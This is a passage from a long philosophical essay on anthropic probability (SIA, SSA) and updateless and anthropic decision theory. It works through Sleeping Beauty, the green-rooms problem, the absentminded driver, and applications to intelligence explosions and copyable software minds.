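Armstrong thinks that all such probabilities lead to paradoxes. In his example for SIA, someone flips a coin and duplicates you immediately if it lands tails, or after a minute if it lands heads. During that minute, there are two of you if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so SIA favours tails by 2 to 1. Afterwards there are two of you either way, and the odds return to 1 to 1. You can predict this change, which seems to break the rule that your current confidence should equal your expected future confidence.

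Several readers of *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* reply that duplication makes people lose information, and a variation shows that they are right. Suppose everyone who exists during the minute has an ink mark on their wrist, and the duplicator doesn't copy ink. After the minute, there are two marked people on tails and one on heads, so a marked person should still favour tails by 2 to 1. Without the mark, the odds change because you can no longer tell whether you were there during the minute or only remember it as a copy. Similarly, in the lottery, if the original version of you had a mark that the copies lacked, that version would keep the odds of one in a million on waking.

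Readers also point out that we already accept some predictable changes in belief. If I toss a coin and kill you on heads, you can predict before the toss that if you survive, you will be certain it landed tails. The change in SIA's odds is therefore unfamiliar, but not an error.

Neal's rule does worse, because its odds depend on how many random digits you have seen. Suppose a fair coin creates one copy of you on heads and 1,000 identical copies on tails. At first, someone with your memories exists either way, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each copy then sees a series of random 0s and 1s. After five digits, the chance that someone has seen your particular series is 1/32 on heads and almost 1 on tails, so the odds are about 32 to 1 for tails. They rise to about 640 to 1 after ten digits and nearly 1,000 to 1 after twenty.

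Every copy knows in advance that this will happen, whichever digits they see. Nobody is duplicated or destroyed after the start, and nobody forgets anything, so the excuse that worked for SIA doesn't apply here, and this is an error by the third standard. It happens because the rule conditions on *someone* seeing your series. Different copies can see different series, so these outcomes aren't mutually exclusive and we can't average over them in the normal way.

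In Armstrong's example against SSA, an act seems to change the past. Suppose one copy of you was created if a coin landed heads and 1,000 if it landed tails, and you know that you are the last one created so far. SSA favours heads by 1,000 to 1. You can pull a lever that will bring the total up to a million if the coin landed heads, and do nothing if it landed tails. If the later copies are in your reference class, pulling the lever makes SSA favour tails by 1,000 to 1.

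Bostrom's barometer analogy applies here too, since SSA doesn't imply that the lever turned the coin over. One reader adds that people who accept non-causal decision theories often find such results tolerable. But you could choose which way to believe the coin landed, and nothing you learned from the coin would constrain you. This damages SSA more than an appearance of magic does, and the same fault appears when the developer's plan makes a storm improbable.

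Armstrong concludes that anthropic probabilities aren't coherent, and that cases with several copies should be handled with decision theory. His examples don't fully establish this, because a loss of information explains the one about SIA.

### If minds become software

Most of these puzzles describe things that people can't do. We can't merge with a copy of ourselves, and Adam couldn't guarantee billions of descendants. If an intelligence explosion produces conscious software, such acts could become routine, because a company could create, copy and merge minds at will.

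Someone who can create minds could also influence what minds believe. If a company promised to run a billion copies of an AI whenever some unlikely event occurred, each copy that used SIA would be inclined to think that the event had happened. An AI that used SSA might become confident that an unwelcome event won't happen just because its developer has promised to create more AIs if it does. Over many repetitions, most of the SIA copies that ever held their belief would be right, while most of the SSA AIs that held theirs at the start would be wrong, so this ability is more dangerous to someone who relies on SSA.

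Both rules also require counting observers, and it may be hard to define what counts as one observer in software. *The Anthropic Trilemma* asks whether a program running on three processors at once has three times as much experience as it would on one. If it does, adding spare hardware could change what an AI should believe about a lottery. Otherwise, we need to know how different two programs must be to count as two observers. SIA's odds of 1,000 to 1 in the lottery depend entirely on counting identical copies separately.

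In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gives a case in which the answer would matter a great deal. Suppose you will be tortured in an hour. Should you make as many copies of yourself as you can, all of whom will escape, so that you can expect to be one of them? The copies would not help the person being tortured, but a rule that counts the copies and the original equally would make that person's prospects look much better beforehand. Dai spent years looking for workable probabilities of future experience, and eventually decided that they should play no role in decisions by agents who can copy and merge themselves. A comment on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* goes further, arguing that without a decision theory, nothing constrains which of these beliefs you adopt.

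## Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Wei Dai responded to these puzzles by proposing that you stop looking for the probability of being a particular copy and choose a policy for all the copies at once. He published the idea in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

### How the procedure works

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program called S. S takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and outputs a decision. A possible world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps once or perhaps a million times. Choosing an output for a given input therefore determines what happens everywhere S runs on that input.

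The procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible worlds and give each a prior probability, ignoring anything you have learned about your own place in them.
2. List the policies you could follow. A policy specifies what to do in every situation you might find yourself in.
3. Take one policy and find every place in each world where someone carries it out.
4. Work out how much you would value each world if everyone in those places followed the policy.
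5. Multiply each value by the world's prior probability and add up the results. Do the same for the other policies, and choose the one with the highest total.

The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w, U(w, π) is the value of what happens there under the policy, and the sum covers all the worlds.

You don't have to decide which of the places in step 3 is yours. If a world contains a million copies of you, they matter because of what they do, not because they make you more likely to be in that world. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts this as "You're all your copies at once", at least until you learn something that distinguishes them.

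Take the earlier bet that wins Sleeping Beauty $2 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. If she can take it at every awakening, a policy of accepting is worth

1/2 × (−3) + 1/2 × (2 + 2) = +$0.50

If only one bet counts per run, the policy is worth −$0.50. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for heads, so she can get both answers right without choosing between 1/2 and 1/3.

### When the policy differs from updating

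Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. You start with $100, and Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. If your policy is to pay, you end up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If your policy is to refuse, you end up with $100 either way.

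Someone following UDT therefore pays, even knowing that the coin landed heads and that they will get nothing in return. Someone who updates on heads considers only the loss. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, a person using either of the two most common decision theories would refuse Omega at this stage, though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

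Usually, though, UDT gives the same answer as updating. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and it gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. The AI's policy for this situation has no effect on the worlds where the first ball was white, so those worlds add the same amount to every option and can't change the choice. Of the worlds where the first ball was red, 4/9 have a red ball next, so the best policy is to answer 4/9. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but here the AI never sets any world's probability to zero.

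The two methods can lead to different choices when your policy also affects worlds that your evidence rules out, as in counterfactual mugging, or when several people in the same world follow it.

Dai's original version chose only the output for the input that the AI had received. He later changed it to choose a complete policy. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the later version, in which the algorithm finds the best policy before it receives any input and then looks up what to do. The change helps when copies have to coordinate. Suppose that two copies of you wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. If each copy chooses only its own button, it has to guess what the other will do. They both win if they follow a policy such as "red in room 1, blue in room 2".

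### Twenty copies in coloured rooms

*Outlawing Anthropics* (Yudkowsky, 2009), published a month after Dai's post, gives an example in which updating seems to make a group of copies accept a bad bet. It uses a "logical coin", an unknown binary digit of π. If the digit is 1 (heads), 18 copies of you wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 (tails), the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and does so only if they all say yes. You care equally about all the copies.

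You wake up in a green room. There are 20 copies either way, so SIA and SSA both make heads 90 per cent likely, provided that the reference class for SSA includes all of them. On heads, the group gains 18 × $1 and loses 2 × $3, a net gain of $12. On tails, it gains $2 and loses $54, a net loss of $52. Saying yes therefore seems to be worth

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60

But before the experiment, the policy "say yes if you wake up in a green room" is worth

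0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20

You would want your future copies to refuse, but each of them would find a reason to accept. UDT uses the second calculation throughout, so it recommends refusing.

The same problem arises for an agent that doesn't care about its copies. Yudkowsky replaced the money with one paperclip created on heads and three destroyed on tails, and imagined an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. After the agent updates, saying yes is worth +0.6 paperclips in expectation, but the same policy was worth −1 beforehand. He concluded that an agent that updates on this sort of evidence would want to change itself to stop doing so. He was uncomfortable with this, because without such updating he saw no way to reject the idea that he was a brain formed by a random fluctuation.

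### The same problem without copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied, "Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?" Suppose 20 ordinary people each draw a marble from a bucket, without putting any back. On heads, the bucket has 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and on tails it has 2 green and 18 red. Everyone who draws green has to say whether to accept the same deal, and it goes ahead only if they all agree. They can discuss a strategy before drawing.

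The numbers are unchanged, so the policy of saying yes is still worth −$20. But there are no copies here, and nobody's existence depends on the coin. Yudkowsky agreed that the problems looked equivalent and that anyone who draws a green marble should be 90 per cent confident that the bucket is mostly green.

The example shows that a correct probability can lead to a bad decision when several people make the decision together. A person with a green marble should think heads is 90 per cent likely, because nine times as many people draw green on heads as on tails. But needing nine times as many people to agree to the group's payment doesn't make the payment nine times as large.

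Another comment in Psy-Kosh's thread points out that the paradox disappears if the experimenter picks one person at random and asks only them. The table compares this version with the original and with a third, in which each person with a green marble decides on a separate payment for the whole group.

| Who decides | Value of the policy beforehand | Value of one "yes" after drawing green |
|---|---|---|
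| Everyone with green, for one payment | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| One random person, if they have green | +$2.80 | +$5.60 |
| Each person with green, for a separate payment | +$56 | +$5.60 |

Updating gives the right answer in the last two cases. It fails in the first because each person acts as if the decision were theirs alone.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies could correct for this by dividing up the responsibility. A copy in a green room is 1/18 responsible for what happens on heads and 1/2 responsible for what happens on tails. Saying yes is then worth

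0.9 × 12/18 + 0.1 × (−52)/2 = −$2

The correction cancels the update exactly, so each copy refuses. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", but I think the suggestion is better than it sounds. It also works in the table's other cases, where each decider bears full responsibility for a payment. But you have to work out how the decisions combine before you know how much responsibility to assign, and by then you could have calculated the policy's value directly.

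### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) sets out anthropic decision theory (ADT), the version of updateless reasoning that Cook applied to alien civilisations. ADT uses only premises that supporters of SIA and SSA already agree on, such as the ordinary probability of the coin, the agent's values, and the fact that the copies are identical.

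Armstrong relies on three principles. The first is that you can commit yourself to a future decision, unless your future self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. Beauty can therefore decide on Sunday what to do when she wakes up. In Bostrom's Incubator, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan, so Armstrong adds the principle that the history of a situation doesn't matter if the people, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. The men in Incubator should then choose as if an earlier person had made a plan for them. The third principle, which he needs only for selfish people, is that people should decide the same way in two situations if the possible combinations of decisions are the same in both and each combination has the same value to each person.

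Two identical copies facing the same choice will both accept or both refuse, so the possible combinations of decisions exclude those in which they disagree. Armstrong calls a restriction like this a *linking*. When the deciders aren't identical, he looks for self-confirming linkings, which come true if everyone involved believes them. For example, if two people believe they will make the same choice and reason alike from that belief, they will make the same choice. The belief that they will make opposite choices isn't self-confirming, because reasoning alike from it would also lead them to the same choice. Someone who follows ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do likewise, then chooses what is best given that linking and the prior probabilities.

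This doesn't let people assume agreement whenever it would be convenient. Suppose one copy of Beauty likes the colour of a betting slip and will pay slightly more for it than another copy will. At prices well below what either would pay, they can assume they will act alike. At a price that only one would accept, they would act differently even if they assumed they would act alike, so the assumption would be false. Armstrong also leaves open how people with different interests should share the gains from acting together, so ADT is incomplete for groups whose members aren't identical.

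### What Beauty should pay for a bet

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes up she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice on both days. If she has total values, she adds up the gains and losses at every awakening, so a policy of buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below £2/3. Someone who uses SIA and treats each coupon as a separate bet would buy at the same prices, because SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3.

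If she has average values and treats the two awakenings as different people, winning twice is no better than winning once. The policy is then worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and she should pay no more than £1/2, which matches SSA with a class containing only her awakenings. The coin is equally fair in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how she values her copies.

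Armstrong noticed that average values also reproduce SSA's trouble with reference classes. Suppose that Beauty averages over her own awakenings and Ω other people who exist however the coin lands. Setting her expected gain equal to her expected loss gives a maximum price of

x = 2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

With nobody else, the price is £1/2, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows. The same formula gives the probability of tails under SSA if the reference class contains the same people. For instance, adding the Prince's two awakenings makes Ω equal to 2, so Beauty will pay 60 pence and SSA gives tails a probability of 3/5. ADT replaces the question of whom to count in the reference class with the question of whose welfare to include in the average. That question is easier to discuss because it is about ethics, but ADT doesn't answer it.

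### Two kinds of selfishness

It is harder to say what a selfish Beauty should pay. In the Incubator version, a machine creates one woman on heads and two on tails. The two possible women, whom Armstrong calls Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, are identical apart from their names, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one created. The table shows how Beauty would value each outcome if each woman created buys a coupon for £x.

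| What happens | Prior probability | Total values | Average values | Selfish about her body | Selfish about her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Most she should pay** | | **£2/3** | **£1/2** | **£2/3** | **£1/2** |

The two selfish columns differ only in the second row. If Beauty identifies with her body, she doesn't care about Snow White's loss. If she identifies with anyone who has her psychology, she does care, because Snow White is who she would have been on heads. Either way, she doesn't care about Snow White's coupon on tails. People who call themselves selfish have rarely had to choose between these views, because in ordinary life each body comes with one mind.

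The copies also disagree about what would be best, since each wants money for herself. An earlier Beauty can't commit them to a plan, so Armstrong has to use his third principle. He admits that someone could reject it for treating linked decisions as a single choice. He thinks the difficulty shows that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that selfish agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to do so.

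This also affects Armstrong's treatment of the Presumptuous Philosopher. A philosopher with total values will bet at enormous odds that the universe is crowded, because vast numbers of copies all collect if they are right. Armstrong thinks these bets are no stranger than other gambles on a small chance of a huge benefit. He argues that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, because only one prize matters to them, but by his own classification this is true only of someone selfish about their mind. Someone selfish about their body would bet like the philosopher with total values, so ADT doesn't remove the strange bets for every selfish philosopher.

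### Pairing a probability with a decision theory

Rachael Briggs showed that if you look for the correct probability by seeing which one leads to good bets, the answer depends on your decision theory. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your act will cause, while under evidential decision theory you consider what you would expect to happen given that you act that way, including what you can infer from your act about the choices of people like you.

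When Beauty considers a coupon, a causal reasoner counts only that coupon, because buying it today can't cause her to buy one on another day. An evidential reasoner realises that if she buys now and the coin landed tails, she buys on both days, so she counts the gain twice. If she cares about her total winnings, the most she will pay is:

| Probability of tails | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
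| SSA: 1/2 | 50p | 67p |
| SIA: 2/3 | 67p | 80p |

The best policy to choose beforehand is to pay up to 67 pence. Two of the four combinations give that price. In the other two, a causal reasoner who uses SSA ignores the second coupon, and an evidential reasoner who uses SIA counts it twice, once in the probability and again in the winnings.

*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009), a doctoral thesis whose chapter on Beauty appeared as a paper in 2010, proves a general version of this using Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone is willing to accept one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock had constructed one against Beauty if she gives heads a probability of 1/2. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening she accepts another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Both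 bets look fair to her, and a tiny bonus makes them attractive. But she loses $5 on heads, and she also loses $5 on tails because she wakes twice and places the second bet each time.

Briggs points out that this Dutch book works only if Beauty is a causal reasoner. An evidential reasoner refuses the second bet because it would cost her $20 on tails. A different Dutch book works against an evidential reasoner who gives heads 1/3. Briggs then proves that a causal reasoner who gives heads 1/3 and an evidential reasoner who gives heads 1/2 cannot be Dutch-booked. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way whenever she has the same evidence, that her choice gives her no evidence about the coin, and that each bet pays only its stated amount.

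Not every form of SSA suits an evidential reasoner. Briggs's rule, which keeps heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday, amounts to SSA with a reference class of only those moments she can't tell apart from her own. With this class, an evidential reasoner in one of Yudkowsky's green rooms gives heads 1/2 and correctly refuses. If her class includes all 20 copies, she gives heads 90 per cent, counts everyone's agreement, and wrongly accepts.

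This narrow class stops cosmologists from learning the temperature of the background radiation, but an evidential reasoner with total values could still bet sensibly on it, since far more people with the same reading would win if that reading were accurate. However, the reasoner would have to bet heavily on a theory they considered no more likely than its rival. Briggs also complains that irrelevant details, such as Neal's fly on the wall, can dramatically change the rule's advice.

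Armstrong argues instead that the Dutch books can't show which probability is correct, because they depend on an assumption about how much each copy values the others. He takes this as a reason to give up on such probabilities and compare decisions directly.

### Games with forgetful players

Later work in game theory extends these results from bets to longer sequences of choices. A standard example is the absentminded driver, who has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home but can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. Suppose that getting home is worth 4, driving past both exits is worth 1, and leaving at the first is worth 0. If he continues past each exit with probability p, his expected result is

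4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p is 2/3. This is the policy UDT recommends.

Battigalli (1997) summarises an observation by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that in such problems the plan that is best beforehand may not look best later, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. When the driver reaches an exit, SIA gives a probability of 3/5 that it is the first. If he now treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits, he will want to continue with probability 1/3, which lowers his expected result from 4/3 to 1. This is the same mistake made by the Beauty who would pay 80 pence. If he considers only what he causes at this exit, and expects to follow the plan at the other, continuing and leaving are each worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

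Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues studied the same two pairings in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). They call a strategy an equilibrium if a player following it never finds a reason to change it. They found that the causal and evidential pairings have the same equilibria unless the player can face two or more indistinguishable situations in a single game, as the driver and Beauty do. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also considered games with several players, and proved that every game in which players forget things has at least one causal equilibrium.

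Evidential reasoners can also go wrong when situations are similar but not identical. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, found cases in which a Beauty who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 chooses badly because her decision in one situation is also evidence about what she does in another. His results favour 1/3 for causal reasoners, but he allows that a different natural class of games might favour 1/2.

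An equilibrium may also be worse than the best policy. The post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* connects UDT to causal decision theory (CDT) with SIA, but only in the direction its title states. The green rooms show that a CDT+SIA policy need not be a UDT policy. If you use SIA and expect the other copies in green rooms to say yes, your own yes makes the deal go ahead and seems to be worth $5.60, so you say yes too. If you expect them to refuse, saying yes gains you nothing. Both patterns are stable, and a causal reasoner inside the room has no way to choose between them. UDT refuses because it compares whole policies, and the policy of accepting loses $20 on average.

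## Using updateless reasoning on an intelligence explosion

Two simple decisions show what changes when people choose a policy without first settling on a probability. One depends on how hard intelligence is to evolve, and the other on how many observers will live after us.

### A precaution that pays only if intelligence is easy

Suppose that intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve. If it is easy, 1,000 civilisations reach our stage; if it is hard, only one does. Each can give up 1 unit of value to take a precaution against an intelligence explosion. If intelligence is easy to evolve, machines are easy to build too, and the precaution returns b units by preventing a disaster. If it is hard, no explosion comes and the precaution returns nothing. All the civilisations reason alike, so either they all take the precaution or none does.

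Someone with total values adds up the results for every civilisation. A policy of paying is then worth

1/2 × 1,000(b − 1) + 1/2 × (−1)

which is positive if b exceeds 1.001. SIA leads to the same choice. It gives easy intelligence a probability of 1,000/1,001, and at that probability the precaution is worth its price if b exceeds 1.001.

For someone who averages over civilisations, the policy is worth

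1/2 × (b − 1) + 1/2 × (−1) = b/2 − 1

so b has to exceed 2. SSA gives the same threshold if the reference class is civilisations at our stage, because the probability of easy intelligence stays at 1/2.

If b is 1.5, the two people agree on the facts but disagree about the precaution. The first sees a gain of 500 if intelligence is easy and a loss of 1 if it is hard. The second sees a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1. As with Beauty's coupon, the second person's answer also depends on who is included in the average. If it also includes 1,000 civilisations that exist whether intelligence is easy or hard and never face the choice, the threshold for b falls from 2 to about 1.002.

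Armstrong also considers someone with different values, who is devoted to a single cause and treats everyone's welfare, including their own, as secondary. Suppose the cause is that at least one civilisation should survive somewhere, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving without the precaution if intelligence is easy. With 1,000 civilisations, it is practically certain that at least one will survive anyway, so this person won't pay for the precaution, however well it works.

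### A benefit for people alive now

The second decision uses the numbers from the doomsday argument. There will be either 2 × 10¹¹ or 10²⁰ observers in total, and the two futures are equally likely. People alive now can fund one of two projects that would benefit only them. The first gives them a total benefit of g if the future is small, and the second gives them a total benefit of h if it is large. Otherwise, each project gives them nothing.

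With total values, the projects are worth g/2 and h/2, so people should choose the project with the larger benefit. Our early place in history makes no difference, just as it makes none under SIA.

With average values, they have to compare

1/2 × g/(2 × 10¹¹) with 1/2 × h/10²⁰

They should choose the first project unless h is more than 5 × 10⁸ times as large as g. This is the same factor by which SSA favoured the small future, but here it arises because the benefit raises the average less when it is divided among more people, not because anyone has become more confident that the future will be small.

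Armstrong claims that his theory removes the extra risk in the doomsday argument, so we have no reason to fear extinction beyond the ordinary evidence. He is right that we have no extra reason for fear, since the probability of each future is still 1/2. But people with average values will make this particular choice as if they believed the doomsday argument.

They won't make every choice that way. The table shows how much weight each set of values gives to the two futures, depending on who benefits.

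| Who benefits | Total values | Average values |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, by a fixed total amount | 1 to 1 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 for the small future |
| Everyone who ever lives, by the same amount each | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 for the large future | 1 to 1 |

In the second row, a larger population no longer dilutes the benefit.

Neither decision affects how many observers there will be, but deciding whether to start an explosion might. Total and average values can then conflict for a purely ethical reason. If an explosion would create 10²⁰ minds whose lives are good but slightly worse than ours, starting it is better according to total values and worse according to average values, even if everyone knows exactly what will happen.

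### Kosoy's objection to Shulman and Bostrom

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI, thought that the evolutionary argument needed this kind of treatment. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, posted under the name Squark, she argued that it may be practically impossible to design a general AI from scratch. She conjectured that the difficulty of finding the best program grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution, which also had limited resources, could have succeeded only by extraordinary luck, and observer selection would hide that luck from us.

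This stroke of luck fits most naturally between chimpanzees and humans, but in the hard-step model, hard steps are spaced fairly evenly over a planet's history. Kosoy tried to reconcile the two by dividing intelligence into two modules. The hard one appeared by luck in a chimp-like ancestor, and natural selection then quickly improved the easy one to take advantage of it. Engineers could copy the hard module from the brain but not reinvent it, so she expected superintelligence to come from modified or emulated human brains.

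When a reader pointed her to Shulman and Bostrom, Kosoy called her handling of observer selection "unforgivably naive", but she complained that they had used SSA and SIA instead of UDT. She thought a correct analysis, combining UDT with her argument about complexity, would support her conclusion, and she hoped to write it up. The post does not include the calculation.

The first decision suggests that the verdict depends on values. Suppose that the argument about complexity makes someone 99 per cent confident that intelligence is hard, and that there would be 1,000 civilisations at our stage if it were easy. They have to prepare either for machines designed from scratch or for superintelligence based on brains, and the stakes for each civilisation are the same. With total values, the weights are

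0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for easy, and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for hard

so they should prepare for designed machines. With average values, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99, and they should prepare for brains. Kosoy's conclusion therefore follows easily from average values. With total values, the argument about complexity would have to outweigh the number of extra civilisations, which is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in Shulman and Bostrom's example.

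A further complication is that Kosoy's conjecture is mathematical, so if it is true, there is no possible world in which it is false. UDT can still give weight to such impossible worlds, as it does for bets on an unknown digit of π. Commenters on Wei Dai's post *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* disagree about whether an agent should stop counting these worlds once it has worked out the answer. Kosoy had no proof, so both sides would presumably still count them here.

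Direct evidence has since tested her conclusion better than any of these rules. Engineers have trained neural networks that speed up AI research, and they didn't have to copy a brain to do it. This doesn't refute the conjecture itself, since Kosoy accepted that human-level AI might be feasible even if the difficulty grows exponentially.

### Which paradoxes disappear

Choosing a policy removes the strange beliefs in the case of the developer who plans to create 10²⁰ conscious machine minds if a solar storm comes. The storm has a 90 per cent chance with or without the plan. Likewise, the chance of a deer limping past Adam's cave stays at 1 in 10,000 whatever he resolves to do.

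But with average values, something like the original trick still works. Suppose that the storm would do a fixed amount of harm, D, to people alive now, and that the machine minds would otherwise be as well off as everyone else. Without the plan, the expected loss per head is 0.9 × D/(2 × 10¹¹). With the plan, it is 0.9 × D/10²⁰, which is 500 million times smaller. The developer therefore has as much reason to make the plan as if it made the storm 500 million times less likely, even though the plan wouldn't spare anyone any harm. This looks like a good objection to average values, and it is at least easier to judge than a mysterious belief about the Sun.

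The lottery with copies also becomes less puzzling. The ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, and a win creates a billion copies of you for ten seconds. Copying leaves the chance of winning alone and adds an average of

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 × 10 = 10,000

seconds of experience, or just under three hours. Whether that is worth anything depends on whether you value extra copies.

Now suppose someone offers everyone awake during the ten seconds a bet that the ticket won. If you have total values and each copy's winnings count in full, you should risk up to $1,000 to win $1, because a billion copies collect if the ticket won. After the merger, only one person collects, so you should risk no more than a millionth of a dollar. Under SIA, your confidence that you won predictably rises and then falls, while under UDT only the number of people who collect changes.

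The table compares the three approaches. SSA's reference class is civilisations at our stage in the first row, all observers in the next two, and the versions of you awake during the ten seconds in the last.

| | SSA | SIA | UDT, total values | UDT, average values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution if b exceeds | 2 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 2 |
| Weight of the small future against the large one, for a benefit to people alive now | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 |
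| Effect of the developer's plan | the storm seems very unlikely | none on the storm | none on the storm | the storm's harm counts for far less |
| Most to risk during the ten seconds for a $1 win | $0.000001 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0.000001 |

Whoever can copy an AI can still influence it, even if it uses UDT. If a company promises to run a billion copies after some unlikely event, an AI with total values will still bet as if the event had happened, unless the copies' decisions have only one shared result, as in the green rooms.

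### Acting without an expectation

Forecasters can use UDT to choose which probability to announce, but not to find out directly whether an explosion is coming. Even then, we must first decide how to add up their scores. In the first decision, suppose that each civilisation states a probability that intelligence is easy and loses the square of its error. The best probability to state is 1,000/1,001 with total values and 1/2 with average values. So you can't learn how likely easy intelligence is from such a forecast unless you also know the forecaster's values.

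Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, recommends updateless reasoning to people who worry that SIA will make them abandon plans they would have wanted to keep. But he warns against discarding epistemology, the study of what we have reason to believe. Observer selection seems to be a question about evidence. People who are selfish, or who reject UDT, can still wonder whether the doomsday argument is correct. Telling them that the question is unimportant on ethical assumptions they don't share doesn't help them.

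Carlsmith also considers the objection that if he prefers SIA but ends up following policies that look like SSA, his defence of SIA may seem empty. Carl Shulman compared this to calling yourself a Democrat while opposing every Democratic policy. Carlsmith accepts that the objection might eventually succeed. But he hasn't yet worked out how values and decision theories interact, and he doesn't want to merge the questions before he has.

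One defence of UDT is that it was meant to answer a different question from other decision theories. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* presents this kind of decision theory as a way of cooperating with your past self. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement with academic philosophers is about what decision theory is for. On this view, UDT identifies the policy you would have wanted to commit to, while other theories identify the best act in your current situation.

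A defender of UDT could add that expectations matter only because they guide choices, and UDT guides choices directly. This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to buy the precaution. It is less helpful to a scientist who wants to report how common intelligence is, because the report's readers will have different values and face different choices.

### Values, priors and linked deciders

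Dai recognised early on that the answers depend on values, writing that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". His example in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* is a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher in which two theories are equally likely and the second implies a trillion times as many people as the first. A one-dollar experiment would show which theory is right. If people skip the experiment and build a power plant based on the second theory, and the first is true, the plant will blow up and kill someone.

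The same decision occurs a trillion times more often under the second theory. With total values, skipping the experiment therefore saves about a trillion dollars for every death it causes. One commenter thought we should clearly pay the dollar, and concluded that he must implicitly reject SIA. But few governments would spend a trillion dollars to prevent one death, so skipping the experiment may be less outrageous than it sounds. Dai compares the choice to Yudkowsky's question of whether to let one person be tortured to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. People who refuse to add up tiny harms in that case can also refuse to do so in this one.

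Dai suggested using this connection to learn about both subjects. Someone with firm convictions about SIA could draw conclusions about their values, or the other way round. A commenter replied that a mistaken conviction about one subject could then lead to mistakes about the other. This danger is greatest for an intelligence explosion, where few people have reliable intuitions about populations of 10²⁰ or the evidence their own existence provides.

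UDT also needs a prior that doesn't already take our existence into account. In the first decision, suppose that someone instead takes it as given that the Earth produces a civilisation, whether intelligence is easy or hard. They also think that any other civilisations will decide independently, so the choice affects only the Earth. The thresholds for b become much higher:

| | Total values | Average values |
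|---|---|---|
| All civilisations make the same choice | 1.001 | 2 |
| The Earth's civilisation exists either way, and the others decide independently | 2 | 1,001 |

In the second row, someone with total values sees an equal chance of gaining b − 1 and losing 1. Someone with average values divides the gain by 1,000 civilisations but doesn't divide the loss, because there are no other civilisations if intelligence is hard.

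The original thresholds return if the prior does not assume that we exist and makes the Earth 1,000 times as likely to produce a civilisation when intelligence is easy. This holds even if no other civilisation chooses as we do. Whether aliens count as linked to us therefore matters a great deal if the prior includes our existence, and hardly at all otherwise. UDT requires us to leave our existence out of the prior, but people who know they exist have to reconstruct what they would have believed without that knowledge, and they may disagree.

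### Large worlds still dominate

Tomasik argues that we should act as if the multiverse is very large, even if we don't think that's more probable, because our choices have more impact if it is. With total values, UDT leads to the same conclusion. If easy intelligence meant 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations, the precaution would be worth taking if b exceeded 1 by more than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no evidence from biology could change that decision, and this insensitivity to evidence was the main reason to be suspicious of SIA.

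SIA's trouble with infinity returns as well. Take the earlier series of hypotheses, in which the kth has probability 1/2ᵏ and 4ᵏ observers. Suppose that a policy gives each observer a benefit of 1 if k is even and a loss of 1 if k is odd. With total values, its expected value is

−2 + 4 − 8 + 16 − …

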